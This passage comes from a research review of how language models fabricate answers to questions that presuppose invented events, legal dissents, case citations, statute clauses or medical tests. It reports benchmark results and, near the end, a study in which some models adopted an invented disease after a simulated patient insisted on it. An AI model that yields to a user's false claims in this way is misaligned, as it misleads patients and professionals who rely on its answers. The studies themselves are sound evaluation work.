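The benchmark is better suited to measuring presupposition, because it uses the same name in several kinds of question, so the real words in the name can't explain differences between them. The six models tested on every name fabricated about twice as often on questions about meaning as on questions about existence, but part of that gap may come from the freer answers that meaning questions allow. Questions about dates and places call for narrow answers, and their average fabrication rates, 22.0% and 28.7%, were still higher than the 16.2% for existence.

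The averages hide large differences between models, though. Gemma 3 12B wrongly accepted 46.5% of the names when asked whether the event existed, and gave a place for 83.5% when asked where it happened. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 10.0% for existence to 4.0% for place and 1.4% for date. A question that presupposes an event doesn't always produce more fabrication, and some models seem to decline most questions about dates and places.

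Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, which used the positions that four German parties had stated before the 2024 European election. One false claim, for example, was that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency. The researchers asked either a direct question, whether this was true, or a loaded one, whether voters had discovered it. GPT-4o correctly denied such false claims in 63.6% of its answers to direct questions. When the question presupposed the claim, it rejected the claim in only 38.1% of answers, accepted it in 41.4%, and gave a vague answer in the rest.

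Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When GPT-4o had correctly answered all six direct questions about a party's position, it rejected the false version in all three attempts for only 52.7% of the loaded questions. The party and the false claim were the same in the direct and loaded questions, so the wording must account for much of the difference.

### Newer, larger and reasoning models

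Jung and Gonen tested the other models on smaller sets, including one of 1,200 entities, with 100 from each of twelve categories. The table gives fabrication rates for some of them, in percent.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
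| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 13.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash fabricated more than its predecessor on all four questions, though the difference on the existence question was tiny. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication fell as the models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. The larger Llama model also fabricated more than the smaller one, but the two come from different releases, so size may not be the reason. Training on a specialist field did not reliably reduce fabrication either. A medical version of Gemma fabricated about half as often as the general model on invented medical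 terms, but medical and legal versions of Mistral fabricated more often than their general counterparts.

GPT-OSS at its low reasoning setting shows the effect of the question most clearly. It wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of the invented events when asked directly whether they existed, but gave a location for about 80% of them when asked where they happened.

GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models and write out intermediate steps before answering, both fabricated more than most of the ordinary models. This does not show that reasoning causes fabrication, because Jung and Gonen did not run the same model with reasoning on and off. GPT-OSS fabricated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one, but at medium it finished only about half of its answers about dates and places before reaching the length limit. The fabrication rates exclude the unfinished answers, so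 the rate at medium might have been higher or lower if the model had finished them.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning and with little or none. It used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each phrased at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with sources supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points. On false claims, GPT-OSS improved from 45.1% with reasoning off to 58.1% at the medium setting. With reasoning, the models still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims at the strongest wording.

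The two studies are compatible. Most of the false claims in the second study concern real subjects, so a model that reasons for longer may recall a fact that contradicts the claim. It usually has no such fact to recall about an invented strike at Dock Hill.

### Whether realistic names draw more fabrication

Jung and Gonen also tested whether features of the names were associated with fabrication. For each name, they calculated the share of 28 answers, from seven models and four question types, that contained fabrications. They then compared this share with the features using Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

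The models fabricated more about names that were closer to a real source concept (a correlation of 0.21) and names to whose wording a language model assigns a higher probability (0.19). Both correlations had the same sign in all seven models, but they are weak. Squaring 0.21 gives about 0.04, so similarity to a real concept accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in the ranking by fabrication. A correlation this small can still be statistically significant over a large set of names.

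Neither figure isolates the effect of naming a real place or organisation. Similarity measures how closely an invented name resembles the name it came from, not whether it mentions something real. "Delta Air train crash" may resemble the name of a real train crash only because both contain "train crash". Names that resemble real ones also tend to have more probable wording, so the two correlations may partly reflect the same thing. To isolate the effect of the real name, a researcher would have to keep "train crash" and replace "Delta Air" with an equally natural name for an airline that doesn't exist.

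When asked what an event was, the six main models fabricated answers for an average of 41.9% of invented festivals but only 24.6% of invented elections. This may be because public bodies document elections on a regular schedule, whereas a city can have any number of small festivals, so an unfamiliar election is more likely to be invented. But the invented election names can also be odder, as in "Polish Amarante municipal election", which could also explain the gap, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

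Models also treat invented names much like rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare names and 0.31 with those for common names. This would be expected if refusal depends on recognition, as it seemed to in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If so, models might abstain less often when asked about an invented Delta crash than an invented Dock Hill strike, because the airline is familiar, but the benchmark doesn't report results for the two kinds of name separately.

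### Three answers about the Delta crash

Jung and Gonen print three answers to a question about the location of the "Delta Air train crash".

Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave "North Tarrytown train disaster" as another name for it. The model fabricated both details, and the alternative name makes the answer more convincing because it makes the crash look like a documented event.

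Mistral 7B's answer began with the caveat that this was not a widely known aviation incident. It then described a Delta incident involving a shuttle train collision at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. The answer openly changed the question, which would have been helpful if the Delta incident were real.

Qwen 3 8B's response was even clearer. It stated that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, but then added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

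The two more cautious answers both fit a train into a story about an airline. Mistral used an airport shuttle, and Qwen used a derailment near Delta's home airport. The false details therefore drew on the real airline. Three answers can't show whether naming a real airline also made false details more likely, since a made-up airline might have prompted a story about an airport shuttle too.

A grader who checks only for abstention would probably pass Mistral and Qwen. But Jung and Gonen checked abstaining answers by hand, and about half of those that made specific claims about related things contained an error.

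None of these is a clear case of silent substitution, such as a model giving the location of a real train crash without mentioning that it was a different event. Some substitutions are harmless, as when a model asked about a "constantflow element" explains "constant flow element", which only adds a space. Others change the subject, as when a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" described a real biological complex instead.

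Jung and Gonen tried to count harmless rewordings, in which the model changes a name but keeps its meaning, because these would mean that the supposedly invented name was real. Of the answers they had scored as fabrication, 3,656 never contained the name exactly as asked. In 327 of these, the model used very similar wording that occurs in the corpus. They inspected 97 of the 327, covering 50 names. The new wording meant the same thing for 25 names and something different for 20, and they could not decide about the other five. Counting all 327 answers as abstentions would lower the average fabrication rate by only 0.45 points.

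They could not reliably count larger changes, such as replacing one crash with a differently named one, so the reported rates may include some accurate descriptions of other events.

### Mixed names and planted names

Bang and colleagues made invented names in two ways. For the first set, a program swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked the results against a database of real names. For the second, language models generated names for businesses in real cities, events in real countries, and product brands. Two models proposed names, a third combined them, and a web search removed any that already existed.

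All 13 models accepted more of the mixed names than of the brainstormed ones, with averages of 57.9% and 24.3%. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed names and 18.7% of the brainstormed ones, while Llama 3.1 405B, the most cautious model, accepted 11.5% and 2.3%.

This may still be consistent with the idea that a real anchor raises fabrication. Most of the brainstormed items had a real city or country attached, but the mixed names have real parts too. When asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model replied that it was a flowering plant from Mexico. That is a sensible guess from the second word, since botanists have named many plants after Townshend Brandegee, who collected in Baja California. A species name assembled from real parts may give a model more to base an answer on than a bookstore's city does.

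Acceptance also varied by subject. GPT-4o accepted 21.8% of the invented medicines but 91.4% of the invented bacteria, although a program made both sets of names by mixing words. Gemma models refused every question about medicines, real or invented, so their perfect score there reflects a general policy about medical advice rather than an ability to spot false names. The choice of model to invent the names also affected the brainstormed set, so Bang and colleagues used three models.

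Their most relevant comparison varies how familiar the place is. They sorted the cities and countries into three groups by how often each appears in books, then compared how often models accepted invented businesses and events there. They report in the main text that acceptance was lowest for places of middling frequency, but in the appendix that it was highest. Their explanation fits the appendix: models have enough information about famous places to detect that something is missing, and so little about obscure ones that they decline. If that is right, fabrication would peak for anchors about which a model has a moderate amount of information. The comparison is a weak basis for any conclusion, because the two accounts of the result contradict each other and the invented names also differed between places.

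### Other tests with real places and people

Few other tests put something invented in a named place, and none of them varies only whether the place is real. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions that mix real and invented places in a city. In one question about Beijing, a model fails if it chooses the invented "Silver Spoon Cafe" or if it chooses "none of the other options", because one of the options is real. This catches a model that rejects everything unfamiliar, but it tests a choice between names rather than what a model would say about the café.

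Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models written descriptions of real neighbourhoods and asked questions about them. Some questions contained a false premise, such as that there were supermarkets nearby. Most of the hallucinations seem to have started with these premises. In Chicago, the models that resisted the false premise hallucinated in at most 2.1% of cases, while those that accepted it did so in 9% to 16%. All of Llama 3.1 8B's hallucinations in Paris came from a single question with a false premise.

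Sometimes the false event comes up partway through a conversation. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, had one model interview nine others about a familiar subject, such as natural selection, and introduce something invented in the fourth turn. One template credits an idea to the "1887 Copenhagen Accords". Copenhagen is a real city, and a model might confuse the invented accords with the real Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 climate agreement. In 18% of conversations, the average accuracy score for the fourth turn fell below half. Baxi did not compare invented events with made-up experts or technical terms, so the figure does not measure the effect of invented events alone.

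Naming a real person can also make an invented event easier to reject. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) suggests a test question about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign. There was no such campaign, and his real campaigns form a fixed list that many models should know well.

*HALoGEN* (2025) tested models on a similar kind of question, about famous meetings that never took place between real people. One question pairs the American comedian Joan Rivers, born in 1933, with the missionary Irene Stefani, who died in 1930, so a model can reject the meeting from the dates alone. GPT-4 Turbo accepted an invented meeting in only 3 of 1,504 answers, and Llama 3 70B in 1 of 1,500. Some older models did far worse, such as Alpaca 7B, which accepted 1,310 of 1,494, but Llama 2 7B accepted only 4 of 1,489. Some models therefore fabricate very little even when a question names two real entities,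 at least when facts about them make the event impossible.

An experiment on small models also suggests that real details can expose an invented one. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity on three groups of 92 historical statements. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. It averaged 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented events, such as a Tang general's campaign against the Arab Empire. It was highest, at 132.8, for real events with one invented act added, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination of 1057 and then presenting the art of flying.

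English GPT-2 models gave the same order, but the two smallest Japanese models did not. However, the middle group also names real people, so the comparison does not separate real anchors from invented ones. Presenting the art of flying is also much stranger than a military campaign, which alone may explain the higher perplexity. Despite the higher perplexity, the Classical Chinese model used expressions of doubt less often for unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than for familiar ones (8.3%).

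## Real judges, cases and statutes with invented dissents or clauses

A court decision has a fixed set of judges and opinions, and the court publishes them. In *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States, four Supreme Court justices wrote dissents, opinions explaining why they disagreed with the result. Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the majority, so anyone who knows the names of the four dissenters can reject a question about her dissent. In 2023, however, ChatGPT attributed a dissent in the case to her.

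### False dissents and false overrulings

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested whether four models from 2023 would accept false premises about real cases. One question asked what a named judge had argued in dissent in a named case. Both were real, but the judge had not written a dissent in that case. The question covered 1,000 Supreme Court cases and 1,000 from the federal appeals courts, one level down. Another question asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled one of its own decisions, or declared it no longer good law, and covered 1,000 decisions that the Court had never overruled.

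Any answer that went along with the premise counted as a hallucination, and one that did not supply the requested information was acceptable. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, appeals courts | False overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8 | 40.8 | 82.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
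| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment still shows how such a test can mislead.

Llama 2's scores were near-perfect partly because it often rejected the false dissent by wrongly stating that the case or the justice did not exist. Dahl and colleagues counted these answers as successful rejections because their other tasks already measured that error. A reader who saw only the table could wrongly conclude that Llama 2 knew who had dissented.

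The researchers included a matched control for the overruling question by asking it, in the same words, about 279 decisions that the Court had overruled. Llama 2 was wrong on 97.2% of those. A model that almost never supplied a year would score about the same as Llama 2 on both sets of decisions. PaLM 2, by contrast, supplied a year for every decision that the Court had never overruled, and was wrong on 85.8% of the overruled decisions.

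GPT-4 gave the right year for only 19% of the overruled decisions, so it may have accepted false overrulings as much because it knew little about the cases as because of the false premise. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more evidence of this limited knowledge. They used a legal database to check 300 statements that models in the earlier study had generated about what a case had decided, and found that only 42 were right.

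GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both accepted more false dissents in appeals cases than in Supreme Court cases. Appeals judges and their cases are much less famous, so this is some evidence that naming a familiar judge or case reduces fabrication. But the two sets of cases differ in more than fame, and PaLM 2 accepted nearly all the false dissents in both.

Dahl and colleagues suggest that false overrulings produced more hallucination than false dissents because the question is more complex. The format of the overruling prompt could also be responsible, since it ended by telling models to provide the year only, which left little room to object. Neither explanation fits GPT-4, which accepted fewer false overrulings than false dissents.

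### Invented cases in a real series of reports

In a separate test, Dahl and colleagues asked whether particular cases were real and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Some of the cases were invented, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262. The citation refers to volume 656, page 262 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes decisions of the appeals courts. It is a hybrid because the parties are invented but the volume is real, and some other decision occupies that page. A lawyer with the volume could quickly look up the page, but a model working from memory would have to recall what is on it or detect that the name was implausible.

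The main version of the existence test used only real cases, so a model could get a perfect score by always saying yes. It could also get a perfect score on the invented cases by always saying no, so the two accuracy rates are informative only together. The table below shows the results for appeals cases, in percent, with the average of the two rates in the last column.

| Model | Real cases it denied | Invented cases it accepted | Average accuracy |
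|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.7 | 3.4 | 86.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3 | 79.9 | 59.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 2.5 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.7 | 0.0 | 92.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored almost perfectly on real cases because it answered yes to nearly every question. It accepted 96.8% of the invented cases for district courts, the lowest level of federal court.

Dahl and colleagues say GPT-4 and Llama 2 have the opposite bias, toward denying that any case exists. The figures above don't support that, since GPT-4 accepted about three-quarters of the real cases and hardly any of the invented ones, and Llama 2 did better still. Llama 2 did show this bias when the prompt included three worked examples (two real cases and one invented), denying every real case at all three levels of court.

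Adding a few examples to the prompt made the most accurate of the four models answer no every time. Even its earlier accuracy may not have come from knowledge of the cases, because invented party names such as "SolarFlare Technologies" can sound more fictional than real ones.

Models also produce citations that mix real and invented parts without being asked to. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests to draft legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. One was "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the decision that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* As with fabricated academic references, the real part makes the citation look copied from a source.

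A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and location did not match. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which are harder to check. Liu and colleagues combined their own research with public lists and identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

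### When a tool can look up the law

All of these models answered from memory. Commercial legal research tools use retrieval instead. They search a database for documents related to the question, then pass them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. In principle this should solve the problem of the Ginsburg dissent, because the database contains the opinions in *Obergefell*.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such tools, and GPT-4 without retrieval, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025. The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Twenty-two of the questions had one of three kinds of false premise.

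Ten questions asked for a case that decided the opposite of a real one. To write them, the researchers picked court documents at random, took a judge's one-line summary of a decision, and reversed it. One asked for a Colorado case holding that people who represent themselves can recover attorney's fees. This attaches an invented decision to a real state and a real point of law.

Another ten questions asked for cases supporting absurd propositions, such as that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. The last two were about Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional jurist who has appeared in legal writing since at least 1989. One asked what he had contributed to the legal field. Because the judge himself is invented, these two are wholly invented probes rather than hybrid ones.

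| Tool | All 202 questions | The 22 false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% accurate, 18% incomplete, about 17% hallucinated | Often corrected the premise |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% accurate, 25% incomplete, 33% hallucinated | Often corrected the premise |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% accurate, more than 60% incomplete, about 17% hallucinated | Seldom hallucinated, but refused most of the questions |
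| GPT-4 without retrieval | Hallucinated more than the three tools | Often corrected the premise |

The answers were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other kind. In one example, Lexis+ AI was asked for a decision holding that negligent government action can violate the right to due process. It replied that intentional interference can violate that right but negligence can't, and cited cases.

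GPT-4 did well here without any documents to consult, so retrieval can't fully explain the results. It also did well despite instructions not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The wording of the questions probably helped, since "I'm looking for a case which holds..." leaves open whether such a case exists, whereas "What did Justice Ginsburg argue in her dissent?" presupposes that she wrote one. The scoring was also more lenient, because for false-premise questions only, a reply that no relevant source could be found counted as correct, though a bare refusal did not. With 22 questions, each one changes a tool's score by about 4.5 percentage points.

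The researchers put the Ginsburg question to Ask Practical Law AI, which failed to correct the false premise and added false information about the case. They ran this trial before creating the benchmark, so the published scores include no question about an invented dissent by a real judge.

### Real documents that do not support the answer

Retrieval changes the form a fabrication takes, because a search engine ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question. When someone asks about something that does not exist, the search engine returns documents about the most similar real thing.

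When asked for notable opinions by Judge Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision from a federal court in Virginia. The search probably picked it because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the order, about 900 words long, uses the word "judge" nine times. Judge Brinkema wrote the decision, but the tool credited Wilgarten and, one sentence later, implied that the author was a Judge Ellis. The decision was not notable either, since only one court outside the same litigation had ever cited it.

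The question contained nothing real, but the answer attached an invented judge to a real case. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and this citation fit that description in a narrow sense because its link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

They therefore score an answer on whether it is correct and whether the sources it cites support it, and count a failure on either as a hallucination. A real citation attached to a false statement is arguably more dangerous than an invented case, because a user who clicks the link finds a genuine decision and may not read further.

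Westlaw's tool made up part of a real law in much the same way. It stated that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late complaint. The rule contains no such paragraph. The model seems to have taken a judge's statement about the rule, from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search had retrieved, and attributed it to the rule itself. The judge's view was probably also out of date, because in 2004 the Supreme Court held that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional.

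The same tool stated that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. The Nebraska decision does not mention the Supreme Court case.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination, and an answer could have more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while errors in reasoning about the documents contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinations, partly because only 11% of the questions contained a deliberate mistake.

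### Clauses that no statute contains

Neither of these research teams planted an invented section in a real statute. Such a probe could cite a section number that does not exist, such as section 61 of an act with 40 sections, which a model could reject using only the act's length. It could instead cite a real section number with invented content, which a model could reject only if it recalled the text fairly well.

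The published sections of a statute form a complete list, because the legislature numbers and publishes every one, but the list is complete only as of a certain date. One of Magesh and colleagues' questions asked whether a six-year time limit applied to certain claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The Supreme Court had found the law ambiguous in 2005, and Congress later changed it. Lexis+ AI identified the question as out of date and cited the new section. A probe built around an invented clause can likewise stop working if a legislature later enacts something similar.

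The available evidence on statutes concerns errors that models made unprompted, not their responses to questions containing false clauses. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answer 21 questions from the Japanese bar exam under three conditions, producing 189 essays. A law graduate found every mention of a law or an earlier court decision and marked it false if the name or number did not match a real one, or if a quotation contradicted the original.

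Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). This is what one would expect if models find fixed sets of sources easier, since the exam draws on a small number of numbered codes, while past decisions are very numerous and keep growing in number.

Another explanation is that articles of the main codes appear in legal writing far more often than most individual decisions do, so they are more common in models' training data. A wrong guess is also more likely to pass as a law than as a precedent. The Japanese Civil Code has more than a thousand consecutively numbered articles, so almost any number a model picks belongs to a real article, and a mention with no quotation might pass even if that article is irrelevant. A made-up date or case number for a court decision usually doesn't match any real decision.

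The gap may also depend on which model produced the citations. OpenAI's o3 produced 60% of all the mentions and 80% of the false ones. These figures combine laws and precedents, so if o3 also cited most of the precedents, part of the gap would reflect its higher error rate rather than anything about precedents.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much results for statutes depend on how strictly citations are scored. Its benchmark has 1,988 questions about Chinese law, and its error types include citing an article that a real law does not contain. A cited statute counts as correct only if its name, number and content are all accurate. The best model, trained specifically to cite statutes correctly, met this standard for only 38.4% of the statutes it cited, yet still beat GPT-4o. A published, numbered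 list of articles does little to prevent errors if a model has to reproduce the text as well as the number. This suggests that a planted clause with a real number would be the harder of the two probes to reject.

In the Japanese study, models had a lower share of false mentions when the prompt included the text of the relevant articles along with sample answers than when it included only the sample answers. The share fell from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. The improvement resembles the benefit of retrieval under ideal conditions, because a legally trained author had picked the articles by hand.

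### Judging an answer by its authority

A retrieval tool's answer can cite a real document on the right subject and still be wrong, so graders need a way to identify the error. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that graders should ask whether the answer has legal "warrant". A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation, is still in force and has the legal weight that the answer gives it.

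In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" can cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would pass both a check for invented citations and a check for relevance.

The grader scores the response separately from the claim. A model may answer, narrow the question, ask for missing facts, warn, abstain or correct a false premise, and the grader decides which the situation called for. One test question asks why Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case. It comes with three scored sample replies.

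| Reply | Source exists | Claim has warrant | Response is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thought marriage policy should be left to the states | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| I can't discuss the case without a citation | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The premise is wrong; she joined the majority, and four other justices dissented | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first reply passes the existence check because the case it refers to is real, even though the dissent is invented. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that existence can be judged more or less strictly and ask designers to state which standard they use. The anchor in a hybrid probe always exists, so the check is useless unless the grader applies it to the invented part.

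Separate scores would also have revealed the error in Llama 2's answer, which rejected the false dissent by denying that a real justice existed, a claim that was false and unsupported. Likewise, the Wilgarten answer would pass for citing a real document and fail for its claim about that document.

Taranukhin and Shwartz also want to weight errors by the harm they could do. If each claim *c* has a weight *w*(*c*), the score is

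weighted error = (sum of *w* over unsupported claims) / (sum of *w* over all claims)

Suppose harmless background statements have a weight of 1 and filing deadlines a weight of 3. A reply with two correct background statements and one deadline from an invented clause would have a weighted error of 60% (3/5), although only one of its three claims is wrong.

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue for a method but offer little evidence yet about how models would score. Their pilot consists of six questions and 18 replies, all of which they wrote by hand. Grading at this level of detail is slow. They estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

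Automation is not yet a good substitute. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had models with search tools look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong. It missed almost half of the incorrect page references.

Hybrid probes spare the grader some work, because no source can support the invented part. The grader still has to decide how firmly a good reply should reject it, which depends on how fully the real judge's or court's record is known. If the probe invents a Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*, the reply "she did not dissent" is fully justified, and a vague refusal deserves less credit. If it invents a precedent from a busy trial court, a model without a complete database of that court's cases is justified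 in saying only "I can't find that case".

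## A made-up test or sign in an ordinary patient history

The legal questions ask directly about the invented dissent or case. A doctor who consults a chatbot usually asks about a patient, and a nonexistent test or disease may be only one detail in the patient's history. A typo, a misheard symptom or an error copied from an older record could put it there, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025).

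### One false detail in each of 300 cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, tested this with 300 physician-validated vignettes, which are short accounts of fictional patients. Each contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Six models interpreted the cases under three conditions: default settings, a prompt with a warning, and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one.

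These vignettes are looser hybrids than a question about an invented paper by Turing. The patient is fictional too, so the real part is the medicine around the invented detail rather than a single named entity. A model can also discuss the patient without mentioning the invented detail, which it can't do when the question is only about that detail.

An answer failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or, as Medical Economics reports, never referred to the detail. An answer that doesn't mention a fake blood test shows neither doubt nor acceptance, so the pass rate probably overstates how often models detected a problem.

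Even with this lenient rule, the models failed in 66% of cases on average under default settings. GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate, at 53%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, had the highest, at 82.7%. Omar and colleagues give a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", but that can't include the warning condition, in which GPT-4o's rate was 23%. The 50% probably comes from the zero-temperature condition, since no model was below 53% under default settings.

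Lowering the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable word, made no significant difference. This suggests that the most probable reply to a fake test result is often an interpretation of it, and that the fabrications are not mostly due to random sampling.

### How much of each name is real

Three of the invented names appear in BlackDoctor's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by False Medical Info*, and they differ in how much information they give a model.

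"Helkand disease" has the least real content, only the word "disease", though it follows the pattern of diseases named after people, such as Parkinson's disease. One chatbot described it as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea". "Rare genetic disorder" is a safe guess for almost any unfamiliar disease named after a person. Nothing in the name suggests intestinal symptoms, so the model may have taken them from the patient's history or from a real disease with a similar name.

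"Cardiac spiral sign" is a new combination of real words. Radiologists often name signs after shapes. The "snowman sign" on a chest X-ray suggests a particular heart defect, and the "whirlpool sign" on a scan can indicate a twisted bowel. A model can therefore infer that a cardiac spiral sign is a spiral shape on an image of the heart, and write a plausible description without having seen the term before.

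"Serum neurostatin" is invented as a routine blood test, but neurostatin is a real, obscure molecule. It is a fatty compound from the nervous system that researchers have studied because it slows the growth of some brain-tumor cells. The rest of the term also resembles real medical language. Serum is the liquid left after blood clots, and the names of many real blood tests begin with the word. "Neuro-" refers to nerves, and "-statin" often marks a substance that inhibits something, as in the hormone somatostatin. A model that called neurostatin a substance found in the nervous system would be right, but a grader who believed the whole term was fictional would mark that answer wrong.

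Some evidence suggests that models use clues of this kind. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models inferred what an invented drug does from the form of its name. If the same happens with tests and signs, models should fabricate more about "cardiac spiral sign" than about "Helkand disease". The headline rates combine all three types of item, so they can't show whether this happens.

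Laboratories add new tests, hospitals use different names for the same test, and no single list covers every sign that radiologists have described, so a model can't know that an unfamiliar test or sign doesn't exist. In a good answer about serum neurostatin, the model would say that it doesn't recognize it as a standard test and ask where the result came from.

### Whether the patient history distracts the model

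The failure rates suggest that a model interpreting a whole case focuses on the diagnosis and accepts one odd result because everything around it is real. If so, the same model might reject serum neurostatin if asked about it alone.

Testing this would require asking about each invented item with and without the patient's history. Omar and colleagues always included the history, but they used short and long versions with the same medical content. The short versions had slightly higher odds of producing hallucinations, whereas the long ones should have produced more if the surrounding text distracts models.

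That is weak evidence against the explanation. The long versions added words rather than findings, so they may have been no harder to interpret. The scoring could also have produced the difference, because an invented detail makes up more of a short vignette, so a model can't as easily pass by leaving it out.

It is also unclear whether the short and long vignettes described the same cases. The study reports 5,400 outputs, which is exactly 300 vignettes × 6 models × 3 conditions, so the total can't include both a short and a long version of 300 cases. Either the 300 vignettes were two versions of 150 cases, or each model saw only one length of each case. If each model saw only one length, the invented details in the short vignettes may simply have been easier to believe.

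Manoranjan and colleagues ran nearly the reverse experiment, keeping the patient's history fixed and varying the disease the patient claimed to have. They gave nine models 1,391 cases written in the patient's own voice. After each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, a simulated patient insisted for three turns that they had a particular condition, without adding any symptoms. The condition was a plausible wrong diagnosis, a real but unrelated disease, or an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome".

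Gemma 3 27B made the invented disease its leading diagnosis in 50.0% of conversations. In one, it replaced a correct diagnosis with "Vorliera syndrome" after a single turn. The rate was 26.2% for MedGemma, a version of the same model with medical training, 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Every model read equally realistic histories, so realism alone is not enough to make a model adopt an invented disease.

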